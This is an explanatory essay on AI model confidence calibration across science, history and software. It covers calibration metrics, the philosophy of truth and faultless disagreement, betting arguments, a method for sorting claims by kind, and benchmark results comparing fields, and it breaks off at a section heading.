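# Should AI models express confidence differently in science, history and fast-changing technical fields?

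## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

A large language model's confidence is the probability, stated or implied, that it gives to its answer being correct. The model may express this as a percentage, a word such as "probably", or a flat tone that readers take for certainty. Calibration is the match between that confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes the standard illustration, weather forecasting, from the statistician Philip Dawid. In 1982 he required that, among days to which a forecaster gives the same chance of rain, the fraction on which it rains should be about equal to that chance.

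Anyone can check a rain forecast the next morning, but whether a language model's answer can be checked depends on the question. Suppose a user asks a model for the value of the gravitational constant, the main cause of the First World War, and the data type that pandas, a Python library for handling tables, gives a column of text by default. Each answer is labelled "90% sure".

The gravitational constant has an answer key, the set of answers that a test counts as correct. NIST's *Newtonian constant of gravitation*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with a standard uncertainty of 0.00015 × 10⁻¹¹. The checker still has to choose how closely an answer must match. In April 2026 NIST reported a new measurement of 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly three of those standard uncertainties lower. Both figures round to 6.674, so a four-digit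 answer can match both, but a six-digit answer can't. Checking a model's "90%" is then routine: the checker asks several hundred questions about measured quantities, collects the answers the model gave with 90% confidence, and counts how many match the key. Because a well-calibrated model gets one in ten of these wrong, a single answer proves little.

Interpretive claims are claims about cause, meaning or responsibility on which informed experts can differ while accepting the same evidence. One example is a model's claim that German policy in July 1914 was the main cause of the First World War. Historians have argued about the main cause for over a century, and no consensus has lasted long, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016). A survey could show whether most specialists now agree with the model, and a marking scheme could show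 whether its answer earns the mark in a particular exam. Neither would show whether German policy was in fact the main cause, so neither provides the outcome needed to test whether the model's confidence in that claim is calibrated.

The pandas question has a definite answer, but that answer has changed. Text columns used to get the type `object`, but since version 3.0.0, released on 21 January 2026, they get `str`. pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026) warns that code which looks for `object` may need updating. A model whose training text predates the release will probably answer `object`. A checker would have marked that correct in December 2025 and wrong two months later, though the model had not changed. The answer is still correct for someone who runs version 2.3. Claims like this are perishable, meaning that they were true when the model learned them but may no longer be true.

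### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways, which Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, call absolute and relative. An absolute score can be taken at face value. Of the answers that get 70%, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other level *q*:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

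A relative score only has to rank answers, with higher confidence on those more likely to be correct. This ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence, is called discrimination.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The tester sorts *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, and weights the gap in each bin $B_m$ by the bin's size:

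$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one; lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random correct answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

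Here are two imaginary models that give the same ten answers, seven of them right, with different confidence.

| Answer | Correct? | Model A's confidence | Squared error | Model B's confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
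| 6 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 8 | No | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 9 | No | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 10 | No | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.21** | 0.7 | **0.09** |

All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero. Model B has six answers at 0.9, all correct (a gap of 0.1), and four at 0.4, one of them correct (a gap of 0.15). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Part of that comes from the tiny sample, since four answers can't be exactly 40% right. Model B does better on AUROC. The ten answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in 18 pairs and equal confidence in 3, so its AUROC is 0.93.

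Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the same always-0.7 case to show that calibration is a property of a whole population of answers, and that a model can achieve it by always stating its average accuracy. Confidence can also be useful for that decision without being calibrated. If Model B's figures all rose by 0.1, its AUROC would stay at 0.93, but the figures would be wrong in a different way. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) found that an AUROC pooled over many subjects can hide a subject in which confidence carries almost no information.

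The Brier score responds to both properties, and a standard decomposition shows how:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the bins. Resolution measures how far accuracy within each bin departs from overall accuracy, so it is higher when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is overall accuracy. Model A's Brier score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and Model B's is 0.015 − 0.135 + 0.21 = 0.09.

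Real models show the same trade-off. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models on factual and mathematical questions. On the 842 questions for which they had every kind of confidence score, the models' stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among repeated samples (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models got only 28% of these questions right, and after statistical recalibration their stated confidence mostly stayed near that average, never exceeding 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to frontier systems.

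The uncertainty term, *a*(1 − *a*), is largest when accuracy is one half, so comparing Brier scores between fields can be misleading. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 frontier models on 200 four-option questions against a baseline program that guesses at random and always gives 25%. The program's Brier score of 0.1875 is better than Model A's 0.21, although Model A is right nearly three times as often, because Model A's accuracy is closer to one half. So a lower Brier score in physics than in history might only mean that accuracy in physics was further from one half. For the same reason, the five models that scored worse than the baseline need not all have been badly calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite certainly was, because it scored 0.367 and no calibrated model can score above 0.25.

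All of these measures require only the model's confidence in each answer and a mark of right or wrong. Most benchmarks in physics, mathematics and coding already supply the mark. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Where the confidence comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. A researcher with access to those probabilities can multiply together the ones for the tokens in an answer. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers usually correct for length by taking the geometric mean. The result measures how expected the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the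 example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the last. A historical explanation can be phrased well in thousands of ways, so any particular phrasing gets a low probability even if the explanation is true.

Token confidence also depends on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and changed only the preceding context. Across five open models and four sets of questions, average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC for stated confidence was 0.702, which falls between those two values, so a claim that stated confidence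 is better or worse than token probabilities means little unless it specifies the prompt.

Repeated sampling requires no access to the model's internals. The tester puts the same question *M* times, with some randomness in the output, and takes the share of samples that match the original answer:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = Y\}$$

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers match. If eight answers out of ten match, its confidence is 0.8. This method works when the model's errors vary, but fails when the model repeats the same error, as it is prone to do with facts that go out of date. For example, a model trained before 2026 may give the outdated answer `object` ten times out of ten, which would count as a confidence of 1.0.

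The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage or a verbal grade along with its answer. Users mostly see confidence in this form or as hedges (words like "probably" or "I think" that lower the confidence a statement conveys). In 2023 Xiong and colleagues found that the percentages mostly fell between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five, and were well above accuracy. In the later *ConfidenceBench*, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale, and its answers with higher figures were right more often. Stated confidence still depends on how the tester asks. Ghosh and colleagues asked their small models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between passing and answering with a penalty for errors. The three measures barely correlated, with a highest coefficient of 0.25. The models passed on 27% of the questions for which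 they gave a figure of 90 or more.

### Four meanings of "differently"

A proposal that models should express confidence differently in science, history and software can mean any of four things.

Expressing confidence differently across fields may mean that the same stated confidence corresponds to different accuracy in each field. Answers given with "80%" confidence would be correct 80% of the time in physics and, say, 65% in history, so a reader would need a separate conversion for each field. Of the four readings, only this one changes what calibration requires. This can also happen unintentionally, when a model is overconfident in one subject and well calibrated in another.

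The proposal may instead be about which claim the number applies to. "German policy was the main cause" and "most specialists now name German policy as the main cause" are different claims, and a model could reasonably give them different probabilities. Likewise, "the default is `object`" differs from "the default is `object` in pandas 2.3". On this reading, 90% keeps its ordinary meaning and applies to a claim that a checker can look up.

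Writers can express the same probability in different ways. Physicists write the gravitational constant as 6.67430(15) × 10⁻¹¹, with the uncertainty of the last digits in brackets. A historian might write "probably", and a programmer might give a version number. The underlying probability can be right even if readers misunderstand how the writer expressed it.

Finally, fields could differ in the threshold for answering at all. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that tell the model to answer only above a stated confidence *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

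$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.5 an error costs one point; at 0.9 it costs nine. A developer could set 0.9 for advice that might break a user's code and 0.5 for a history quiz, and leave the calibration of the model alone.

Experiments can measure the threshold below which a model tends to abstain separately from its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B was equally likely to answer or abstain at 38.6% confidence when it had no instructions about when to abstain. It only partly followed explicit thresholds, with a one-point increase in confidence offsetting an increase of about two thirds of a point in the threshold. Training may improve this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that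 teaches a model to choose between answering and abstaining based on a target in the prompt, which an earlier method failed to do.

### The uniform view and the field-specific view

People who hold the uniform view think one standard of confidence should apply in every discipline. Answers marked "80%" should be right four times in five, whatever the subject. If a model gets history questions wrong more often than physics questions, it should give its history answers lower numbers, which makes a special rule for history unnecessary. A common scale also lets someone with limited time sort a mixed batch of answers by confidence and check the least certain first. If a question has no checkable answer, the model should give a probability for a closely related claim that does have one, or give no probability, whether the subject is chemistry or history. Wording and thresholds for answering can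 still differ between fields on this view, provided that a given probability means the same thing in all of them.

On the field-specific view, the standard should vary with the discipline because what counts as being right varies. Specialists have an agreed way to state the uncertainty of a measured constant. An account of why a war began has to stand up to evidence and argument, but no later event will show whether it was right, so a percentage implies a test that doesn't exist. A good answer would instead explain which accounts historians defend and why. For software, a good answer would name the version and the date, since a probability alone doesn't tell the user what could make the answer wrong. Supporters can add that errors do more harm in some fields than in others, and that trained readers already understand their discipline's conventions for expressing doubt. On this view, a model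 that met a single numerical standard everywhere could still express confidence badly in history, and evaluators should judge it there by historians' standards.

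## Working out what would make a claim correct

The field-specific view depends on the idea that what counts as being right varies with the discipline. This could mean that there are different kinds of truth, so that a statement about gravity and a statement about justice are true in different ways. More modestly, it could mean that "true" means the same everywhere and fields differ only in their subject matter and evidence. The choice between these readings matters because a model that is 80% confident in a claim is, on the face of it, 80% confident that the claim is true.

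### One kind of truth or several

Each traditional theory of truth suits some claims better than others. According to the correspondence theory, a sentence is true if it matches the facts, which seems right for sentences about ladders. But "Speeding is illegal" seems true because it fits with a body of law, and the coherence theory describes that better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) calls this the scope problem: a theory that is plausible in one area becomes implausible when its supporters extend it to every area. Truth pluralists conclude that there is more than one way of being true.

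Many pluralists follow Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). Looking back on the book's motivation in *A Plurality of Pluralisms* (2013), Wright suggests that supporters of the rival theories each said something plausible about one area but extended it too far. For instance, calling a joke funny shouldn't commit anyone to comic facts that exist independently of people.

Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, restates the book's main claims. A sentence is capable of being true if people can negate it, put it after "if", and believe or doubt it, and if there are accepted standards for asserting and withdrawing it. "Sushi is delicious" passes this test as easily as a sentence about boiling water, but passing doesn't settle what its truth would consist of. Wright holds that there is a single concept of truth, which he characterized with platitudes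 such as "to assert is to present as true", but that the property behind the concept can differ from one area to another. In chemistry that property may be accurate representation of the world, while in matters of taste it may amount to almost nothing.

If the properties differ, pluralists have to explain why they are all forms of truth. Michael Lynch pressed this demand in *Truth as One and Many* (2009) and answered that truth is a role which different properties can play. Similarly, a chess player wins by checkmate and a football team by scoring more goals, but both have won. All true sentences then have something in common, because each has a property that plays this one role. Moderate pluralists accept a shared truth property of this sort, while strong pluralists deny that there is one.

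Deflationists think that the whole search for truth's nature is a mistake. For them, almost everything there is to know about truth is in the schema

$$\text{“}p\text{” is true if and only if } p$$

The word "true" lets people endorse statements without repeating them, as in "what Chen said is true", whether the subject is physics, law or comedy. W. V. Quine and later Mark Sainsbury argued that claims about trees, cruelty and humour differ because those things differ, so pluralists don't need different kinds of truth to explain the variety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to football, where a team can score from a corner or off an opponent's foot without there being two kinds of goal, and says pluralists have yet to answer the objection adequately.

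The deflationary reply is persuasive for the purpose of setting a model's confidence. Laboratories can measure the gravitational constant but not the justice of a treaty, which explains, without any theory of truth, why only the first has an agreed answer to check against. Pluralists also accept that *p* is true if and only if *p*, so on either theory a model's confidence in *p* should equal its confidence that *p* is true. Pluralism therefore gives no reason to let "80%" mean one thing in physics and another in history, but it could still change what a model should conclude when informed people disagree.

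### Disagreement without a mistake

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Kölbel defined a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes *p*, another believes not-*p*, and neither has made a mistake. Most people think this happens with taste, such as when one diner finds sushi delicious and another finds it disgusting.

A short proof seems to rule out disagreements in which neither person is mistaken. Suppose one person believes *p* and another believes not-*p*. If *p* is true, the second person believes something untrue, and if not-*p* is true, the first does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake, whatever the subject.

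Realists, in Kölbel's classification, accept the proof. The strictest hold that one diner is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Milder realists allow that both diners may have handled the evidence without error. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a view of this type, on which one side may believe something false even though both follow the norms for forming beliefs. Kölbel finds this puzzling because it is unclear how someone who had all the relevant evidence and reasoned perfectly could reach a false belief, or why they didn't hold back from a firm view.

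Kölbel instead changes the premise about mistakes. He holds that a proposition is true relative to a perspective, and that a person errs only by believing something untrue from their own perspective. Where everyone must share a perspective, as with the number of chairs in a room, faultless disagreement remains impossible. John MacFarlane's related view makes truth depend on the standards of whoever is assessing the claim. Wright objects that this doesn't make the disagreement faultless, because each diner who assesses the other's view will find it false. Wright's own solution uses the thin kind of truth that he assigns to taste, on which calling the other diner's opinion "false" expresses disagreement without accusing anyone of an error.

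These positions have different consequences for confidence. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to "the Treaty of Versailles was unjust" and is then told that equally informed specialists are evenly split. If there is a fact about whether the treaty was just, the split is evidence that the model may be wrong, and 80% looks too high. Wright holds that if the disagreement is faultless, neither side has a reason to become less confident just because the other disagrees. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* treats this as a defect in relativism, since disagreements ordinarily give people a reason, at least sometimes, to revise their beliefs.

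Wright's account of how people talk about taste suggests a middle position. "The sushi is delicious" is a stronger claim than "I'm enjoying the sushi", and a diner who finds that the whole table dislikes it will usually retreat to the weaker one. Widespread disagreement rules out the stronger claim without showing that the diner's reaction was mistaken. A language model doesn't taste food, so it can't retreat to its own reaction in the same way, but when specialists are divided it can replace "the treaty was unjust" with a statement of who thinks so and why. That seems better than lowering its stated confidence from 80% to 50%, which readers may take as a forecast.

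It is also unclear how far faultless disagreement extends beyond food and comedy. Wright mentions aesthetics, some matters of social propriety and, for some people, ethics, but also cites psychologists who found that ordinary people often treat morality as objective. Disagreements about the main cause of a war differ from disagreements about food because historians accuse each other of missing documents and of weighing them badly.

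People may disagree about how confident to be without either side being at fault, which philosophers call faultless disagreement. Kölbel imagines two football followers who share all their evidence but started with different probabilities. One thinks Brazil will probably win the World Cup and the other disagrees. On a subjective view of probability, both can be entirely reasonable. But no event will settle whether a treaty was just in the way the final will settle whether Brazil wins.

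### Confidence in a value judgement

Realists can interpret "70% confident that the treaty was unjust" in the ordinary way, as a probability that a certain fact holds. Expressivists have more to explain, because they believe that value judgements express attitudes such as disapproval and don't describe facts. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, concluded that people can't really dispute questions of value. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn want to keep ordinary reasoning about values, including disagreement and doubt.

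Michael Smith argued that they can't keep all of it, because a value judgement varies in two ways. A person may be fairly sure that the treaty was grossly unjust, or completely sure that it was slightly unjust. If the judgement is only an attitude, its strength can represent how sure the person is or how serious the injustice was, but not both. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, replies that some versions of the view can represent both. He adds that expressivists already have to explain how value judgements work inside logically complex sentences, and that any version able to do this will also have the means to meet Smith's challenge.

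If Sepielli is right, expressivism allows value judgements to have probabilities. Smith's distinction is useful even to people with no interest in expressivism, because a user who reads a model's "70% unjust" could easily take it for a measure of how unjust the treaty was. Someone testing a model should ask separately how serious the wrong was and how confident the model is.

### A probability for a mixed statement

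The statement "the treaty was signed in 1919 and it was unjust" combines a date, which historians can establish from archives, with a moral judgement. If the two halves are true in different ways, pluralists about truth need to say in which way the whole statement is true. Christine Tappolet raised this difficulty, which Edwards (2009) illustrates with the sentence "this cat is wet and funny".

The problem also affects reasoning. Suppose someone argues:

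1. Every treaty that the winners dictate to the losers is unjust.
2. The winners dictated this treaty to the losers.
3. Therefore this treaty was unjust.

The argument is valid, which normally means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But premise 2 is a historical claim and the conclusion is a moral one. If each has its own kind of truth, there seems to be no single property that the argument preserves.

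JC Beall answered with an idea from many-valued logic, which allows more than two truth values. Logicians mark some of these values as "designated", and an argument is valid if designated premises always lead to a designated conclusion. Pluralists can treat each way of being true as a designated value. Tappolet's reply, *Truth Pluralism and Many-valued Logics* (2000), questions whether this avoids the problem, since being designated looks very much like being true in general, the shared property that pluralists were trying to do without. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this objection counts only against strong pluralism, because moderate pluralists already accept a shared property.

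Pluralists have several accounts of what makes a conjunction true. Lynch's view is that "A and B" is true when each half has whatever property plays the role of truth in its own area. Edwards proposes that a conjunction is true in a further way because both halves are true, although critics complain that this explains little about the further way. Another proposal ranks the ways of being true by weight and gives a conjunction the lighter of its halves' two ways. Similarly taking the lower of two probabilities can give too high a confidence in a conjunction, since two independent claims with probabilities of 80% and 70% have only a 56% chance of both being true.

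Probability theory does require one scale for both halves. Whatever the connection between A and B, the probability of the conjunction must satisfy

$$\max\bigl(0,\;P(A)+P(B)-1\bigr)\;\le\;P(A \wedge B)\;\le\;\min\bigl(P(A),\,P(B)\bigr)$$

A model that gives 99% to the date and 60% to the injustice must give the whole statement between 59% and 60%. The formula adds and compares the two figures, which makes sense only if they measure the same kind of thing.

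Pluralists can accept this. The common scale measures confidence that a claim is true in some way, whatever its truth consists in. Someone can be 90% sure of passing a written exam and 70% sure of passing a driving test, and can work out the chance of passing both, even though passing the first means scoring enough marks and passing the second means satisfying an examiner on the road. So the mixed statement gives no reason to use separate scales of confidence for history and ethics.

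Both examiners will eventually announce a result, but nobody will do the same for the claim that the treaty was unjust. A reader given a single figure of 60% for the mixed statement can't tell that nearly all of the doubt concerns the half that nobody can check.

### What betting arguments establish

The best-known argument that confidence should follow the laws of probability is based on betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats 60% confidence in a claim as a willingness to buy or sell, for 60p, a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. Suppose a model gives 60% to "the treaty was unjust" but 70% to "the treaty was signed in 1919 and was unjust". A bookmaker can sell it a ticket on the longer claim for 70p and buy one from it on the shorter claim for 60p. The model is then 10p down before either ticket pays.

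| What is the case | Ticket the model bought | Ticket the model sold | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 1919 and unjust | Receives £1 | Pays £1 | Loses 10p |
| Unjust, but not signed in 1919 | Receives nothing | Pays £1 | Loses £1.10 |
| Not unjust | Receives nothing | Pays nothing | Loses 10p |

The model loses in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Someone is vulnerable to one if and only if their confidence breaks the laws of probability.

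But if nothing will ever settle a claim, the bookmaker can't know which tickets to pay. When the rules return all stakes on undecided bets, the model gets its 10p back and loses nothing by being inconsistent. Taken literally, then, the argument gives the model no reason to change its figures.

The philosopher David Christensen reads the argument less literally. He takes the sure loss as only a sign that something is wrong with the beliefs themselves, whether or not anyone bets. Here the fault is treating the longer claim as more probable, when the treaty can't be both unjust and signed in 1919 without being unjust. This criticism applies to unsettled claims too, because it concerns whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

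Whether confidence in a value judgement and in its denial must add up to 100% depends partly on the logic one accepts for values. Suppose a model gives 60% to "the treaty is unjust" and only 20% to "the treaty is not unjust". A bookmaker who pays the model 80p for two tickets, each worth £1 if its claim is true, is sure to profit only if one of the claims must be true. Classical logic guarantees this, because it holds that every statement or its negation is true. In his earlier work, Wright proposed suspending that rule for matters of taste. Someone who extends his proposal to justice can't call the model's loss certain.

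Even at its strongest, the betting argument shows only that a model's probabilities should be consistent with each other. A model that gives 60% to "unjust" and 40% to "not unjust" meets that standard, and so does one that gives 95% and 5%. Only a record of outcomes could show which model is better calibrated, and value judgements have no outcomes to record.

A probability can be useful even if no outcome will settle the claim. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, distinguishes two functions of confidence, guiding action and representing the world. Someone who is 30% confident that a practice is seriously wrong may sensibly avoid it if they give up little by doing so. But that person has weighed the moral considerations themselves. A user who gets "30%" from a model has no record of accuracy to rely on and, unless the answer comes with an explanation,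 no reasons to examine.

### A procedure for sorting claims

A developer can use these arguments without choosing a theory of truth, because setting confidence only requires asking what would show that a claim is correct. Pluralists, by contrast, need a way to decide which area a sentence belongs to, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* lists this among the problems they face. For example, "Causing pain is bad" mentions something physical, something mental and something moral. One suggestion is to go by the predicate, so this sentence would be moral because it calls something bad.

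The procedure has two steps. Split the statement into its event parts (what happened, or what is the case), its causal parts (what brought something about) and its evaluative parts (what was good, bad, fair or worth it). Then ask three questions about each part:

- What evidence would settle it?
- Who could judge that evidence?
- Can the answer change with time?

A model might write this about medicine: "US guidelines advise healthy people over 60 not to start taking daily aspirin, because it can cause serious bleeding and its small benefit for the heart isn't worth that risk."

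| Part | Kind | What would settle it | Who could judge | Can the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidelines advise against starting | Event | The current text of the guidelines | Anyone who looks it up | Yes, at any revision |
| Daily aspirin can cause serious bleeding | Causal | Trials that assign people at random to aspirin or a placebo | Clinicians and statisticians | Hardly, though new trials can refine the size of the risk |
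| The benefit for the heart is small | Causal, with a judgement of size | The same trials, once someone has said what counts as small | Clinicians and statisticians | Yes, for example if other treatments make heart attacks rarer |
| The benefit isn't worth the risk | Evaluative | Nothing by itself; trials give the odds of each outcome but not how much each one matters | The patient, with medical advice | Yes, with the patient's health and priorities |

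A claim about what a medical guideline recommends can go out of date. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts whose advice many American doctors follow, left it to people in their sixties with a raised risk of heart disease to decide whether to start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. In 2022 it recommended that people aged 60 or over not start taking aspirin for this purpose. A model can be almost certain about what the panel said in 2022 but less certain that the advice still stands, so it should give the year in its answer.

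The bleeding claim shows that causal claims aren't always open to dispute. Researchers can give thousands of people aspirin and thousands of others a placebo, then count the bleeds in each group, but they can't rerun July 1914 with a different German policy. Both claims are causal, but a model's confidence in each should depend more on what evidence researchers can get than on that label.

A percentage is least useful for the evaluative part of a claim. Two patients can accept every figure from the trials and still choose differently, because one has watched a parent die of a stroke and the other fears a bleed more. The model can be highly confident that the panel judged the benefit too small to justify starting treatment, but it shouldn't carry that confidence over to the judgement itself. How to score a model on the judgement is a separate problem, which also arises wherever experts disagree.

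Even a small word like "because" can add a claim. It could introduce the panel's stated reason, which anyone can check in its report, or the model's own argument for the advice. A single word can also mix different kinds of claim that can't be separated by splitting the sentence. In "some humans are disadvantaged", an example from the philosopher Gila Sher, "disadvantaged" combines facts about society with a view of what people ought to have. The best a checker can do with such a word is ask what the speaker would count as evidence that it applies.

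Other fields contain every kind of claim, as medicine does. A historian states that a treaty dates from 1919, argues about why its drafters wrote it as they did, and may call it unjust. Physicists measure constants, try to explain why two laboratories got different values, and argue over whether a larger collider would be worth its price. In software, the current default text type in pandas is a fact that can go out of date. Whether the change of default made a program faster is a causal question that a timing test can answer, and whether it was good design is a value judgement. A model that followed a rule of being confident in physics and tentative in history would be too tentative about the treaty's date and too confident about whether to build the collider.

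Sorting by kind of claim has drawbacks. Someone has to split each sentence into claims, and two people may split it differently, whereas most test questions already have a subject label. The subject can also matter among claims of the same kind, since a model may know the dates of modern treaties much better than those of medieval ones. A tester would therefore do well to record both the subject and the kind of claim. If a model turned out to be overconfident in history, the tester could then see whether it was overconfident about dates, which have an answer key just as physical constants do.

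## Measuring and correcting confidence field by field

Suppose a model answers 100 physics questions and 100 history questions, giving every answer 80% confidence. It gets 90 right in physics and 70 in history. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But it is 10 points underconfident in physics and 10 points overconfident in history. A student who uses it only for history will get 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, instead of the 20 they would expect from 80% confidence.

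A tester who has these results can correct the model's figures to 90% for physics and 70% for history.

| | Physics | History | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Answers correct | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| ECE before correction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score before correction | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Brier score after correction | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| AUROC before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
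| AUROC after correction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The mean Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.15, a drop equal to the square of the gap (0.1² = 0.01). The drop looks small because most of the score comes from not knowing which answers are wrong, such as the 30 in history, and the correction doesn't change that. For the same reason, AUROC stays at 0.5 within each field. It rises over the mixed set because a correct physics answer now ranks above a wrong history answer. That helps someone checking a mixed batch, but not someone with only history answers.

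Separate corrections don't require separate standards. After the correction, 70% means 70% in both fields, which is what the uniform view asks for.

The tester also needs enough questions. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 questions will typically differ from that by about 4 points by chance, so a gap of 10 points is probably real. On 25 questions the typical difference is 8 points, and a gap of 10 would be weak evidence. A benchmark of 1,400 questions in 56 subjects has only 25 per subject.

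### Confidence across subjects in 33 models

The corrected second version of Cacioli's Metacognitive Profile Atlas compares subjects on a larger scale. In March and April 2026, it tested 33 models from eight families, including Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, on 1,500 questions. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 250 in each of six subject groups. Every model chose an answer from A to D and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same format, so the way the questions were asked can't explain differences between groups.

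| Group of subjects | Mean AUROC | Models for which it ranked first | Models for which it ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | .750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | .703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | .697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | .688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | .662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | .655 | 2 | 7 |

In the atlas, models judged their own answers slightly better on average in the humanities than in science, but the difference is small enough to be chance. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the applied group, which includes law, medicine and accounting, scored higher than every group except factual recall. No other difference between groups remained significant. Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact, which a model either recalls or doesn't, while in a formal problem a model can reach a wrong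 answer through a series of plausible steps. The atlas doesn't test this explanation.

The six groups were of little use for predicting where a model's confidence would be informative. Across models, AUROC in two subjects from the same group correlated no more strongly than AUROC in two subjects from different groups (0.173 in both cases). So a tester who learns that a model's confidence works well in physics can't assume that it works well in chemistry, even though both are natural sciences.

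The profiles of single models are even less reliable. Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves and computed each model's six-group profile on each half. The two versions had a median correlation of only 0.16, mainly because strong models give few wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Half of the 198 combinations of model and group had 20 errors or fewer. A few contrasts are too large to be noise. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, roughly chance, on natural science, though these scores come from an incomplete run of 981 questions.

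A software fault produced the most striking profile in the first version. The confidence scores of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B appeared to be close to chance, with an AUROC of .530, because the program that read its replies failed to find a confidence figure in 980 of the 1,500 and entered 50 for each of those. On the replies with a real figure, the AUROC was .800. Missing figures were more common in some groups than others, so the fault could have been mistaken for a difference between fields.

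The atlas measures only discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it can't show in which subjects the stated confidence is too high. Its humanities questions have predetermined correct answers, so they don't test confidence in interpretive claims.

### Differences between fields or differences in difficulty

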